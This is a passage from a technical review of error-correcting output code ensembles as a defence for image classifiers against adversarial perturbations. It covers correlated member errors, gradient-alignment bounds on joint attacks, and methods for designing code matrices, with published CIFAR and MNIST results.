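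$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{d}{\sigma_0^2 + \sigma_c^2\,d/2} < \frac{2}{\sigma_c^2}.$$

The effective distance cannot exceed 2/σ_c² for any code matrix, however long. With σ₀² = 0.6 and σ_c² = 0.2, this cap is 10. Two-versus-rest codes with distances of 8, 16, 32 and 64 then have effective distances of 5.7, 7.3, 8.4 and 9.1. With independent noise of the same total variance, the effective distances would equal the code distances.

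Real image data show the same levelling off. Kumoi and colleagues used a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, to turn images into features, and trained simple logistic-regression members on those features. They drew random sets of columns and measured how far the error exceeded that of a large pool of columns:

| Images | Classes | Excess error at *d* = 1 | Excess error at the largest distances | Distance where the gain levels off |
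|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 4.4 points | 0.07 points (*d* ≈ 38) | about 38 |
| CIFAR-100 | 12 | 5.1 points | 0.09 points (*d* ≈ 85) | about 36 |
| ImageNet | 16 | 1.5 points | 0.11 points (*d* ≈ 71) | about 24 |

Distance matters more when there are many classes. With 256 ImageNet classes, the shortest binary code misclassified 87.1% of images and the two-versus-rest code misclassified 12.8%. An ordinary multi-class logistic regression misclassified 15.6%.

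Yet a larger code distance sometimes failed to reduce error. On CIFAR-100, a three-versus-rest code had 2.5 to 4.5 times the distance of the two-versus-rest code, but its error rate was 0.2 percentage points higher. To find out why, Kumoi and colleagues relabelled the images at random according to a second network's probabilities, so that they knew the true probabilities and could measure each member's noise. Noise attached to classes explained most of the correlation between members (an R² of 0.64 to 0.83), and the three-versus-rest code's average effective distance was at most 1.04 times that of the shorter two-versus-rest code. The model was less accurate about the size of the gap in error rates. Its prediction was about six times too large, and when the members' actual errors replaced Gaussian noise, it wrongly predicted that the three-versus-rest code would have the lower error rate.

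All of these members used the same fixed features, which limited how much their mistakes could differ. Separately trained networks may share less noise.

### An attacker searches for joint failures

The Gaussian model does not include an attacker. A random change to a CIFAR-10 image is spread over 3,072 dimensions, so typically only about 1/55 of its length lies along any one member's gradient. An attacker who has the members' weights can concentrate the whole change in harmful directions and target several members at once.

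A simple linear model gives the price of doing so. Suppose each of *k* members has an L2 radius *r*, meaning that a change of length *r* along its gradient just flips its bit. Take each gradient in the direction that makes the bit wrong, and let ρ ≥ 0 be the cosine of the angle between any two of them, so that ρ = 1 means the same direction and ρ = 0 means unrelated directions. **Derivation 3:** the smallest change that flips all *k* bits has length

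$$r\sqrt{\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}}.$$

By symmetry, the best change points along the sum of the *k* unit gradients. Moving the input by *c* times that sum pushes each member by *c*(1 + (*k* − 1)ρ), which must equal *r*. The change has length *c*√(*k*(1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)), and substituting for *c* gives the formula.

| Members to fool | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.25 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.00*r* | 1.51*r* | 1.26*r* | *r* |
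| 8 | 2.83*r* | 1.71*r* | 1.33*r* | *r* |
| 16 | 4.00*r* | 1.84*r* | 1.37*r* | *r* |

If *k* members have completely unrelated gradients, fooling them all thus takes a change only √*k* times as large as fooling one. The factor is about the same under the L-infinity measure if the gradients are spread over many pixels. Sixteen such members that can each be fooled by a change of 1/255 could all be fooled by a single change of about 4/255, half the usual limit. This may partly explain why Philippon and Gagné's ordinary ensemble of sixteen networks kept only 0.4% accuracy under attack.

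The formula also allows a comparison between a code and a majority vote. Forcing a tie in a 16-bit code with *d* = 8 means fooling four members, which takes a perturbation of size 2*r* if their gradients are unrelated. Forcing a tie in a vote of sixteen members with the same radii means fooling eight, which takes a smaller perturbation than 2*r* only if ρ, the alignment between the members' gradients, is above 1/7. If ρ is below 1/7, the vote is the better defence.

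An attacker without the members' weights has a harder problem. *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2024) describes it as a gap between the adversarial example that works best on the attacker's few substitute models and the one that would work best on all models of that kind. A white-box attacker on a coded ensemble has every member's weights, so does not face this gap.

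### Why adversarial examples transfer

The size of ρ depends on why separately trained networks share weaknesses. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) traces these weaknesses to the data. Images contain patterns that predict the class well but that a tiny change can reverse. Networks trained on different samples of similar images are likely to learn the same brittle patterns, so an example that exploits them in one network also works on another. The paper tested this with training sets in which only brittle patterns were useful for predicting the label. The architectures that learned most from these sets were also the ones to which adversarial examples transferred most often.

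Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) offer a newer explanation in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. They start from the observation that networks represent more features than they have dimensions, so the features' directions overlap and a change aimed at one feature also affects others. Correlations in the data determine which features overlap. In small artificial networks, 5% of attacks transferred between two training runs when the inputs were uncorrelated, 33% when they were correlated in pairs, and 98% when correlations ran through all the inputs and forced every run into nearly the same arrangement. In vision transformers, a type of image classifier, the classes' directions also overlapped in similar ways from run to run. Stevinson and colleagues say that overlap is enough to cause adversarial examples but isn't the only cause. They measured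 the overlap in a final layer that has one direction per class, which a one-bit member lacks, so it's unclear how much of this applies to output codes.

Whatever the cause, one would expect it to show up in the gradients. For linear models, *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) proves that transfer is directly related to the similarity of the models. Deep networks need a second condition, as *TRS* (2021) showed by bounding transfer from both sides. Let *S* be the largest cosine between two networks' loss gradients on any input, *B* a limit on the gradients' size, and β a limit on how fast the gradients change as the input changes. A small β means a smooth network. The probability that an attack with L2 budget ε fools both networks into the same target class is at most

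$$\frac{\xi_1+\xi_2}{\ell_{\min}-\varepsilon B\left(1+\sqrt{\frac{1+S}{2}}\right)-\beta\varepsilon^2},$$

provided the denominator is positive. Here ξ₁ and ξ₂ are the networks' average losses on clean images, and ℓ_min is the smallest loss that either assigns to the target class on a clean image. The square root comes from geometry. A single direction cannot follow two different gradients fully, and at best it lies halfway between them.

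According to the formula, unrelated gradients achieve little alone, since the factor in brackets falls only from 2 to 1.71 as *S* falls from 1 to 0. Large or rapidly changing gradients can still drive the denominator to zero, and the bound then guarantees no protection. The companion lower bound shows that similar gradients between smooth networks guarantee that many attacks transfer. The paper illustrates two wiggly decision boundaries whose gradients are at right angles almost everywhere, but which run so close together that a slightly larger step crosses both.

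In the experiments in *TRS*, penalising gradient similarity alone did not protect an ensemble from a strong attack. An ensemble trained this way on CIFAR-10 kept 56.1% accuracy under FGSM at a perturbation budget of 0.02, but fell to 0.0% under 50 steps of PGD at a budget of 0.01. Adding a penalty on large gradients in the neighbourhood of each image raised accuracy under PGD to 50.5% at 0.01 and 15.1% at 0.02. These budgets are smaller than the standard 0.031, and adversarially trained single networks have since done far better, so the contrast between the two penalties matters more than the absolute accuracies. Choosing dissimilar columns for an output code resembles the first penalty but does nothing to limit large gradients.

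*Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports that making the members smoother, by lowering their Lipschitz constant (the limit on how fast their outputs can change), made each one more robust but also made them more alike. More attacks then transferred between members, which limited the ensemble's robustness.

Adversarial training seems to involve the same trade-off. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* tested four kinds of ImageNet classifier against plain PGD at 4/255. Examples made on an undefended network fooled it every time but fooled the other undefended networks only 2.8% of the time. Examples made on one adversarially trained network fooled the others 5.8% of the time, even though direct attacks on these networks succeeded only 14% to 42% of the time. Transferred attacks were therefore roughly a fifth as successful as direct ones. Shared architecture did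 not explain this, because attacks hardly transferred between defended and undefended versions of the same network. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) suggests that attacks transfer because adversarially trained networks all learn to rely on the same meaningful regions of the image.

In Derivation 3's terms, adversarial training raises both *r* and ρ, but it can still make the ensemble harder to fool. If *r* triples while ρ rises from 0 to 0.5, the perturbation needed to fool four members grows from 2 to 3.8 times the original radius.

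Tests of individual members can miss a rise in ρ. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues further trained 20 varied digit classifiers on labels from a single teacher network. Fooling 85% of the classifiers then took substantially fewer different altered images, while the success rate of attacks on each classifier barely changed.

### Different tasks on the same images

Members of a coded ensemble usually share their images and often their architecture, and differ in how they group the classes. Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness*, give the most direct theory of what different tasks add. They consider a network with a shared body and a separate output for each of *k* tasks, and an attacker who tries to raise the average loss over all of them. For small changes, the attacker's success is proportional to the length of the average gradient. If every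 two tasks' gradients have the same correlation ρ, their theorem makes that length proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(k-1)\rho}{k}},$$

which is the reciprocal of the factor in Derivation 3. Unrelated tasks reduce it as 1/√*k*, and identical tasks don't reduce it at all. In experiments with up to eleven tasks on street and indoor scenes, the gradient shrank as tasks were added, and training on several tasks improved the labelling of objects under a joint attack by up to 7 points.

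Those tasks included estimating depth and finding edges, which require different information from the image. Two groupings of the same ten classes may not require such different information. A member that has to separate airplane and horse from ship and frog could learn to recognise all four and then sort them into groups. If members learn this way, different groupings give only limited protection.

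To see the limit, suppose each member adds up evidence for the classes in its 1-group and subtracts evidence for the rest. Suppose also that the evidence for each of the *M* classes depends on its own direction in the image, at right angles to the others and equally strong, and that every member has radius *r*. **Derivation 4:** a change of length

$$r\sqrt{\frac{M}{2}}$$

flips every member that separates the true class from the target class, however many there are.

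The change lowers the evidence for the true class and raises the evidence for the target by the same amount, *t*. Each of these members puts the two classes on opposite sides, so both parts of the change push its bit the wrong way, by 2*t* in total. A member's gradient has length √*M*, so flipping its bit takes a push of *r*√*M*, and *t* must be *r*√*M*/2. The length of the change is therefore *t*√2 = *r*√(*M*/2).

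For ten classes the limit is 2.24*r*, the perturbation size needed to fool just five members with unrelated gradients, and adding columns cannot raise it. The effective distance is capped in a similar way, except that the noise attached to a class arises by chance in that case, while here the attacker creates it on purpose.

Derivation 4 fails if members learn their groupings from patterns of their own, without recognising the classes. Networks could learn either way, and the evidence so far is indirect. Shi and colleagues' result for frogs suggests that members can learn to recognise at least one class whatever their grouping. Other similarities between networks can also help attacks transfer. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) tested detectors for faked images, which are also binary classifiers. It found that one attack transferred best between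 detectors with the same underlying network, and another between detectors with the same pretraining and training data. Those detectors all had the same task, so the study does not show how much giving them different tasks would have reduced transfer. It does suggest that members starting from the same pretrained network can inherit common weaknesses before they learn their groupings.

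## How is a code matrix built?

The designer of a code matrix chooses which tasks the ensemble members learn, but not which patterns they pick up from the images. In a good matrix, the rows are far apart, so that an attacker has to flip many bits, and the columns are dissimilar, so that the members are less likely to fail on the same altered image.

Hamming distance alone is a poor measure of how much two columns differ. Song, Kang and Tay (2021), in *Error-Correcting Output Codes with Ensemble Diversity for Robust Learning in Neural Networks*, give an example with three classes. The columns 1, 0, 0 and 0, 1, 1 differ in every position, yet both separate the first class from the other two, so a change to an input that fools one ensemble member will probably fool the other. A better measure is column separation, the smallest number of classes that must change groups to turn one division into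 the other. It equals the Hamming distance or the number of classes minus that distance, whichever is smaller. For ten classes, it is at most 5.

Keeping both the rows and the columns well separated is easy in a short code and harder in a long one. For ten classes, the Plotkin bound limits the row distance to about 5/9 of the bits, so a larger distance requires more columns, and each new column must differ from all the others. **Derivation 5:** a code for ten classes can have at most 46 columns if every pair of columns has a separation of at least 3.

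If any two tasks in a ten-class code must differ in where they put at least three classes, the code can have at most 46 columns. The *N* columns and their complements then make 2*N* strings of ten bits, any two of which differ in at least three positions. Each string forms a group with the ten strings that differ from it in one bit. No string can belong to two groups, because the strings at their centres would then differ in at most two positions. The groups therefore contain 2*N* × 11 different strings, and only 1,024 strings of ten bits exist, so *N* is at most 46. A 64-bit code must therefore contain at least two tasks that differ only in where they put one or two classes.

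### Exhaustive codes

There are 2^*M* ways to fill a column for *M* classes. Two of them are constant and define no task, and the others form complementary pairs, with both columns in a pair defining the same task, so there are 2^(*M*−1) − 1 different tasks. The exhaustive code has one column for each task. Its first class has a 1 in every column, and the rows below contain every combination of bits for the other classes except all 1s. The seven-bit code for airplane, ship, frog and horse is the exhaustive code for four classes.

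Any two rows differ in 2^(*M*−2) columns, because once one class is in the 1-group and the other in the 0-group, each of the remaining *M* − 2 classes can go in either group. For ten classes, the code has 511 bits and a row distance of 256, enough to correct 127 errors. The column separation is only 1, however, because almost every task in the code has another that differs from it in the placement of a single class.

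The exhaustive code is so long that it is mainly used as a set of columns to choose from. Of its 511 columns for ten classes, 126 split the classes five against five, and each of these separates 25 of the 45 pairs of classes. Another 210 split the classes four against six and separate 24 pairs each. The ten columns of the one-hot code separate only 9 pairs each.

### Hadamard codes

James Joseph Sylvester's doubling method builds Hadamard matrices, starting from a single +1. Each doubling puts three copies of the current matrix at the top left, top right and bottom left, and a copy with all signs reversed at the bottom right:

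$$H_1 = (1), \qquad H_{2n} = \begin{pmatrix} H_n & H_n \\ H_n & -H_n \end{pmatrix}.$$

After two doublings the matrix is

$$H_4 = \begin{pmatrix} + & + & + & + \\ + & - & + & - \\ + & + & - & - \\ + & - & - & + \end{pmatrix}.$$

Doubling a Hadamard matrix preserves its defining property, that any two rows differ in exactly half their positions. If two rows of the new matrix come from different rows of the old one, they differ in half of the left part and half of the right part, even if one has reversed signs on the right. If they come from the same old row, they agree throughout the left part and differ throughout the right.

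Four doublings give a 16 by 16 matrix, and any ten of its rows form a 16-bit code with the maximum distance of 8. The first column is constant and defines no task, so the code has only 15 tasks.

A calculation shows that two columns of a Hadamard code can define nearly the same task. Suppose the rows and columns of the 16 by 16 matrix are numbered from 0, and rows 0 to 9 represent the ten classes. In the top eight rows, the right half of the matrix is a copy of the left half, so columns *j* and *j* + 8 divide classes 0 to 7 identically. They differ only in the signs for classes 8 and 9, which are reversed.

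In the usual order of the CIFAR-10 classes, column 1 groups airplane, bird, deer, frog and ship against automobile, cat, dog, horse and truck. Column 9 defines the same task with ship and truck swapped. The codewords for airplane and automobile differ in eight columns, which divide the first eight classes as follows:

| Columns | On the airplane's side | On the automobile's side |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 9 | bird, deer, frog | cat, dog, horse |
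| 3 and 11 | cat, deer, horse | bird, dog, frog |
| 5 and 13 | bird, dog, horse | cat, deer, frog |
| 7 and 15 | cat, dog, frog | bird, deer, horse |

The eight bits come from only four distinct divisions of these classes. An attacker needs four wrong bits to create a tie between airplane and automobile, and the members for columns 1, 9, 3 and 11 can produce them. Those four columns use only two of the divisions, so the attacker has to overcome only two if members with nearly the same task fail together. The same is true of all 28 pairs among the first eight classes, so a code can have the best possible row distance and still repeat its tasks.

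Choosing rows 0, 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 8, 9, 10 and 15 of the same matrix instead avoids the problem and keeps the row distance at 8. Every pair of the 15 non-constant columns then has a separation of 4, and each column splits the classes four against six. At this length, a designer can therefore get dissimilar columns without giving up row distance.

### Random codes

Choosing every bit at random is simpler, and works better as codes grow longer. Two random codewords of *N* bits differ in *N*/2 positions on average, with a standard deviation of √*N*/2. The closest pair is a few standard deviations below that average, a gap that is large relative to *N*/2 in a short code and small in a long one. A common remedy is to generate 10,000 random matrices and keep the one whose two closest rows are farthest apart. Researchers call the result a dense code. This procedure does not check whether the columns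 are alike.

Philippon and Gagné added such a check in what they call a guided random search:

1. Draw a random codeword for each class in turn, and redraw it until it is far enough from all earlier ones.
2. When the matrix is complete, measure the distance between every two columns, and between each column and the complement of every other.
3. If any of these distances is too small, replace a randomly selected row with a new one that still meets the row threshold, and measure again.

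They had to relax the column thresholds as the code grew:

| Bits | Smallest row distance allowed | Smallest distance between two columns | Smallest distance from another column's complement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| 32 | 16 | 2 | 1 |
| 64 | 32 | 1 | 1 |

The first ten rows of the Sylvester matrix would fail the 16-bit test, because columns *j* and *j* + 8 differ in only two classes. The thresholds for 64 bits exclude only exact repeats and complements.

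Derivation 5 shows why the 64-bit code could not keep a threshold of 3, but it doesn't rule out 2. There are 255 tasks that put an even number of the ten classes in each group, and any two of these have a separation of at least 2. Random search may be a poor way to find 64 of them that also keep the rows 32 apart. Column separation matters because the 16-bit code was the most robust of the three, which Philippon and Gagné attribute to its more dissimilar columns.

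### Variation of information

Song and colleagues compare columns by the information they carry about the classes. Suppose someone knows which group a class belongs to in column *A*. How uncertain are they about its group in column *B*? The variation of information is this uncertainty plus the uncertainty in the opposite direction. In symbols,

$$\mathrm{VI}(A,B) = H(A) + H(B) - 2I(A,B).$$

Here *H* is the entropy of a column, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the share of classes in each group. *I* is the mutual information between two columns, the sum of *s* log₂(*s*/(*ab*)) over the four combinations of groups, where *s* is the share of classes in both groups and *a* and *b* are the shares in each one separately.

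Take columns 1 and 9 of the ten-row Sylvester code. Both split the classes evenly, so each has an entropy of 1 bit. Four classes are in the 1-group of both columns, four are in the 0-group of both, and the last two have one of each. The shares are 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, compared with 0.25 each for unrelated columns, so

$$I = 0.8\log_2 1.6 + 0.2\log_2 0.4 \approx 0.278, \qquad \mathrm{VI} \approx 2 - 0.556 = 1.44 \text{ bits}.$$

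The same calculation for other columns puts this value in context:

| Compared with a column that splits ten classes evenly | Variation of information |
|---|---|
| The same column, or its complement | 0 bits |
| One class moved to the other group | 0.75 bits |
| Two classes swapped (columns 1 and 9) | 1.44 bits |
| An unrelated division (columns 1 and 2) | 1.97 bits |

The measure treats complements correctly without a separate rule. It also favours even splits, because an uneven column has less entropy.

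Finding the matrix with the best combination of row distance and variation of information is NP-complete, so Song and colleagues use simulated annealing. This method changes the matrix at random and sometimes accepts a worse one, to avoid getting stuck early. It tries to minimise

$$\sum_{i \ne j} \frac{1}{\mathrm{dist}(r_i, r_j)^2} + \eta \sum_{m \ne n} \frac{1}{\mathrm{VI}(c_m, c_n)^2},$$

where the *r*s are rows, the *c*s are columns, and η gives the two sums roughly equal weight. The sums cover all pairs because most changes don't affect the closest pair, and a search that looked only at that pair would rarely know whether it was improving.

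An exact repeat makes the second sum infinite, so the search will never select one. Near repeats add much less to the sum. Columns 1 and 9 agree on eight of the ten classes, yet they contribute 0.48, only modestly more than the 0.26 from the unrelated columns 1 and 2.

To test whether column separation matters, Song and colleagues compared two 30-bit codes on CIFAR-10. The first came from their search, and the second consisted of the first 15 columns of that code and their complements, so its rows were still far apart but every task appeared twice. Accuracy on clean images was 85.1% for the first code and 84.0% for the second. Under PGD with a budget of 0.04, accuracy was 71.6% for the first and 31.1% for the second. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest L2 change that alters the answer, it was 80.8% and 56.0%.

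This result is in the expected direction, but its size is hard to trust. A separately generated 15-bit code kept 49.9% accuracy under the same PGD attack, so using 15 tasks twice each appears to have been worse than using 15 tasks once. With hard decoding, duplicating every bit should change nothing. Accuracy also stayed between 48.5% and 50.2% from 15 to 25 bits, then jumped to 71.6% at 30. Part of the difference may come from chance in training or from the attack working better on some ensembles than others.

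Columns can also use more than two symbols, so that each member sorts the classes into three or four groups. This allows larger distances between rows. But a column with *q* symbols can carry up to log₂ *q* bits of information about the class, and Song and colleagues expected an ensemble to be less robust when its members' outputs carry more of this information. Accuracy did not fall with more symbols when they tested this using PGD aimed at the members' unrounded outputs, with a budget of 0.04. It was 79.1% with two symbols, 80.2% with three and 80.4% with four. They suspected that their settings for this attack were not the best ones, so the question remains open.

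### Integer programming

Annealing and random search find good codes but don't show how much better a code could be. *Integer Programming-based Error-Correcting Output Code Design for Robust Classification* (Gupta and Amin, 2021) uses a solver to select columns from the exhaustive code and to prove how close the selection is to optimal.

Each column *i* of the exhaustive code gets a variable *x_i*, which is 1 if the code includes the column and 0 otherwise. The program is

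$$\begin{aligned}
\text{maximise}\quad & t \\
\text{subject to}\quad & t \le \sum_{i\ \text{separates}\ a,b} x_i && \text{for every two classes } a, b,\\
& \sum_i x_i \le L, \\
& x_i + x_j \le 1 && \text{for every two columns that are too close}.
\end{aligned}$$

The first constraint makes *t* the minimum row distance, the second limits the code to *L* columns, and the third keeps similar columns apart. For ten classes, there are 511 variables. If columns must differ in at least three classes, 11,475 pairs of columns are too close.

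The number of these pairs grows quickly with the number of classes, reaching 616 million for 18 classes. Gupta and Amin reduce the number of constraints by drawing a graph with a point for each column and a line between every two columns that are too close. If every column in a group is joined to all the others, the code can include at most one of them, so a single constraint such as *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ ≤ 1 replaces all the constraints on pairs within the group. The single constraint is also stricter at an intermediate stage, when a solver allows fractions. Setting all three variables to ½ satisfies every constraint on a pair but violates the single constraint, because they add up to 1.5.

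An edge clique cover is a set of such groups that covers every line in the graph. Finding the smallest cover is too hard in general, but an approximate method reduced the 11,475 constraints to 695 in a fraction of a second. For 18 classes, it reduced 616 million constraints to about 1.07 million in just under three hours.

The program can also account for balance if uneven columns are removed from the catalogue in advance. It can account for similarity between classes if the objective is replaced with target distances for each pair of classes.

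The rule for similar columns fails to exclude near complements, which is the purpose of its upper limit. Gupta and Amin follow Dietterich and Bakiri in requiring the distance between two columns to lie between ρ and *L* − ρ. With *L* = 20 and ρ = 3, the upper limit is 17, but a column for ten classes has only ten entries, so the distance can never exceed 10. The figure of 11,475 confirms that the limit has no effect, because it is exactly the number of pairs that differ in one or two classes. By the same count, the program allows another 2,550 pairs that are complements except in one or two classes. The solver could have chosen these pairs, though it may not have.

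For ten classes and 20 columns, the solver found a code with a minimum distance of 10 and proved that no code with a larger distance satisfies the constraints. The Plotkin bound allows 11, but no 20-bit code for ten classes reaches it, so keeping the columns apart did not reduce the distance. If such a code existed, adding one bit to each codeword to make its number of 1s even would make every distance even and raise the minimum to 12. The 45 pairs of codewords would then need at least 45 × 12 = 540 separations, but each of the 21 columns separates at most 25 pairs, for a total of at most 525.

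For 13 to 18 classes, the solver reached its 30-minute limit with codes whose distance was one or two bits below the upper bound it had established. For 20 to 50 classes, Gupta and Amin gave the solver a random sample of about 2,000 columns and got codes whose distance was within 10% to 16% of the Plotkin bound.

An optimised code can give its members difficult classification tasks. On MNIST, with linear classifiers as members, the optimised code classified 80.4% of digits correctly, compared with 92.0% for a one-versus-one scheme, which trains a separate member for each pair of classes. A straight boundary is often enough to separate two digits, but not two arbitrary groups of five digits. With convolutional networks as members, the optimised code was more accurate than the one-versus-one scheme, at 98.8% compared with 94.5%.

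### The optimised code under attack

Gupta and Amin trained the members separately, without adversarial training, and added their outputs to get a score for each class. They then attacked the combined score with PGD under the L-infinity measure, using five random seeds. The attack took 30 steps on CIFAR-10 and 100 on MNIST. The table gives accuracy in per cent at different budgets:

| Code | CIFAR-10, no attack | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | MNIST, 0.1 | MNIST, 0.2 | MNIST, 0.3 |
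|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised | 76.3 | 24.0 | 19.2 | 16.5 | 83.6 | 30.0 | 4.8 |
| Dense | 75.5 | 24.2 | 12.8 | 11.6 | 84.1 | 43.5 | 16.3 |
| One-versus-rest | 71.3 | 2.8 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 70.7 | 6.7 | 0.9 |
| One-versus-one | 68.8 | 4.7 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 59.2 | 7.9 | 0.7 |

The two codes with well-separated rows did much better than the two simple schemes, though one-versus-one had 45 members and the optimised code only 20. The optimised code did not consistently beat the dense one. On MNIST, the dense code was clearly more robust at the larger budgets, even though its minimum distance was smaller: its rows were 8 to 14 apart, while every pair in the optimised code was exactly 10 apart. Gupta and Amin suggest that a code should put more distance between classes that are hard to tell apart, which would mean that the dense code's arrangement happened to suit digits better than photographs.

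The size of the ensemble does not explain its advantage. In a control reported in an earlier version of the paper, Gupta and Amin (2020) used the same code to join 20 untrained networks and trained them together as one ordinary classifier. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0.3% at a perturbation size of 8/255. Training the networks separately on different tasks therefore made a difference, at least against this attack.

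They also measured how often pairs of members erred together, dividing the number of images that both got wrong by the number that both got wrong or both got right. On CIFAR-10 images altered by PGD at 8/255, these ratios were almost ten times as high as on ordinary images. Choosing dissimilar columns did not stop the attacker from making members fail together.

On CIFAR-10, the optimised code's accuracy fell by 52 points at a perturbation budget of 2/255, but by less than three further points when the budget doubled from 4/255 to 8/255. Fragile members should fail as the budget grows, so this plateau suggests that the attack had no useful gradient on some images. Gupta and Amin tried to avoid this problem, known as gradient masking, by attacking the same scores that the ensemble used for its predictions, but they also recommended further tests with attacks that don't need gradients.

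### Codes for hundreds of classes

The exhaustive code doubles in length with every extra class, so selecting from it becomes impossible for problems with many classes. Gupta and Amin (2022), in *Scalable design of Error-Correcting Output Codes using Discrete Optimization with Graph Coloring*, instead build the matrix a few columns at a time. They start with one random, balanced column. A small integer program then adds the one or two columns that most increase the minimum row distance while keeping all columns sufficiently different. Here the limit on column distance depends on the number of classes, so it can exclude columns that are nearly complements of each other.

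The solver can use graph colouring to find how much improvement is possible. Each class is a point in the graph, and two points are joined if their codewords are at the current minimum distance. Adding one column gives each class a new bit, and adding two gives it one of four strings (00, 01, 10 or 11). The minimum distance rises only if every pair of joined classes gets different strings. This is the same as colouring the graph so that joined points have different colours, with two colours available for one new column and four for two.

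Suppose three classes are all at the minimum distance from one another. Adding one column cannot raise that minimum, because two of the three classes must get the same bit. Adding two columns can give them 00, 01 and 10, which raises the minimum by 1. If five classes are all at the minimum distance from one another, two columns cannot raise it, so the solver can stop searching for an improvement. Working out the number of colours took less than two seconds on average, even for 500 classes.

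The resulting row distances are close to the Plotkin bound, but random codes catch up as the number of classes and columns grows:

| Classes | Columns | Plotkin bound | Greedy method | Best of 10,000 random codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 24 | 13 | 12 | 9 |
| 24 | 48 | 25 | 22 | 18 |
| 48 | 96 | 49 | 43 | 37 |
| 100 | 200 | 101 | 88 | 80 |
| 500 | 1,000 | 501 | 444 | 441 |

A designer using the greedy method doesn't have to fix the number of columns in advance. They can train the first members, measure accuracy, and add columns until it stops improving, keeping every member already trained. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 93.4% with 5 columns to 95.6% with 10, and did not change noticeably with 15.

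A Hadamard code is harder to shorten. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 95.5% with 15 columns but only 74.7% with 5. The likely reason is that columns 0 to 7 of the Sylvester matrix give classes 0 and 8 the same bits, and likewise classes 1 and 9. With only the first five columns, each pair shares a codeword, so the ensemble can classify at most about 80% of images correctly. On CIFAR-100, keeping the first 50 columns would leave 36 pairs of classes with shared codewords and reduce accuracy to about 64% of its full value. Gupta and Amin measured 39.3% with 50 columns and 62.0% with 100, a ratio of 63%.

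At full length, the choice of code hardly affected clean accuracy. With 15 columns on CIFAR-10, the greedy, Hadamard and dense codes all scored between 95.1% and 95.6%, and an ordinary network scored 95.4%. Only tests under attack could therefore justify preferring one of these codes as a defence, and Gupta and Amin report only clean accuracy here. They expect their codes to have some robustness and describe dense codes as not robust. This fits poorly with their earlier results, where the dense code kept 11.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and beat the optimised code on MNIST.

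Those earlier results also came from weakly trained members. The optimised code had a clean accuracy of 76.3% on CIFAR-10 in the 2021 paper. Gupta and Amin reached 95.6% using the earlier design method with 15 columns and a better training procedure. The robustness of these better-trained members is unknown.

Communications engineers have worked on the same design problem. Wan, Alpcan and colleagues (2022) presented *Efficient Error-correcting Output Codes for Adversarial Learning Robustness* at ICC, a conference on communications. *Contrastive ECOC* (2025) cites their work but learns the code instead of fixing it before training.

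## Should the code be fitted to the classes and the data?

A code matrix determines how far apart its rows are and how much its columns differ, but not which class gets which row. Shuffling the rows changes neither property, so designers often assign them in the order the classes are listed. The order does change what the members have to learn. With the CIFAR-10 classes in their usual order, column 1 of the Sylvester matrix separates airplane, bird, deer, frog and ship from the rest. If the four vehicles and frog get those five rows instead, the split is closer to the everyday distinction between vehicles and animals, and the member trained on that column no longer has to separate deer from horse or ship from truck.

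For some codes, it makes no difference which class is assigned to which row. Swapping ship and frog in the seven-bit code for four classes only rearranges the columns, because that code already contains every possible task. The one-hot code is also unaffected. Other shorter codes contain only some of the possible tasks, and the assignment of classes to rows determines which ones.

A rough model predicts which orders give easy tasks. Suppose that each pair of classes has a difficulty *w*, and that the difficulty of a task is the sum over the pairs it separates. **Derivation 6:** the total difficulty of all the tasks in a code is

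$$\sum_{a<b} w_{ab}\,\mathrm{dist}(r_a, r_b),$$

where *r_a* is the codeword of class *a*. Each pair counts once for every column that separates it, and the number of such columns is the Hamming distance between the two codewords. The total is therefore smallest when the classes that are hardest to tell apart have the closest codewords. If all codewords are equally far apart, as in a Hadamard code, every order gives the same total.

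### Trying every assignment

Dietterich and Bakiri tried several random assignments of codewords to classes and found no significant difference in accuracy. Evron, Onn and colleagues (2023), in *The Role of Codeword-to-Class Assignments in Error-Correcting Codes*, tried every possible assignment. Ten codewords can be assigned to ten classes in about 3.6 million ways, but there are only 511 different binary tasks, so they trained one classifier per task and reused those classifiers for every assignment.

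They did this for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and yeast, a small biological dataset that also has ten classes. The ensemble members were linear classifiers for the images and decision trees for yeast. Two of the codes were random, one with 8 bits and a minimum distance of 3, and the other with 15 bits and a minimum distance of 5. The third was a 15-bit Hadamard code with a distance of 8.

With the 8-bit code on MNIST, accuracy ranged from about 77% for the worst order to about 88.5% for the best. The members' average training loss explained 78% of the variance in accuracy, so the good orders were mostly those with easy tasks. Accuracy varied much less with the Hadamard code, as Derivation 6 would suggest. The derivation doesn't explain the small variation that remained, since tasks that separate equally difficult sets of pairs can still differ in difficulty.

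To find out what made an order good, Evron and colleagues compared two tables. One holds the distance between every two classes, which they estimated from how often simple one-versus-rest classifiers confused them. The other holds the Hamming distance between the two classes' codewords. After scaling both tables to the same overall size, they computed

$$s = \lVert D_{\text{class}} - D_{\text{code}} \rVert_F,$$

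the square root of the summed squared differences between matching entries. A low score means that similar classes have similar codewords. On CIFAR-10 with the 8-bit code, accuracy averaged about 32.5% for the orders with the lowest scores and 25.5% for those with the highest, compared with about 29% in the middle. All three figures are low because the members were linear classifiers working on raw pixels.

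The pattern held on larger problems. CIFAR-100 has far too many codeword orders to try them all, so the researchers started from random orders and repeatedly made the swap of two codewords that improved the score most. They measured class similarity using a language model's numerical representations of the class names, and even this crude measure led to orders that clearly beat random ones.

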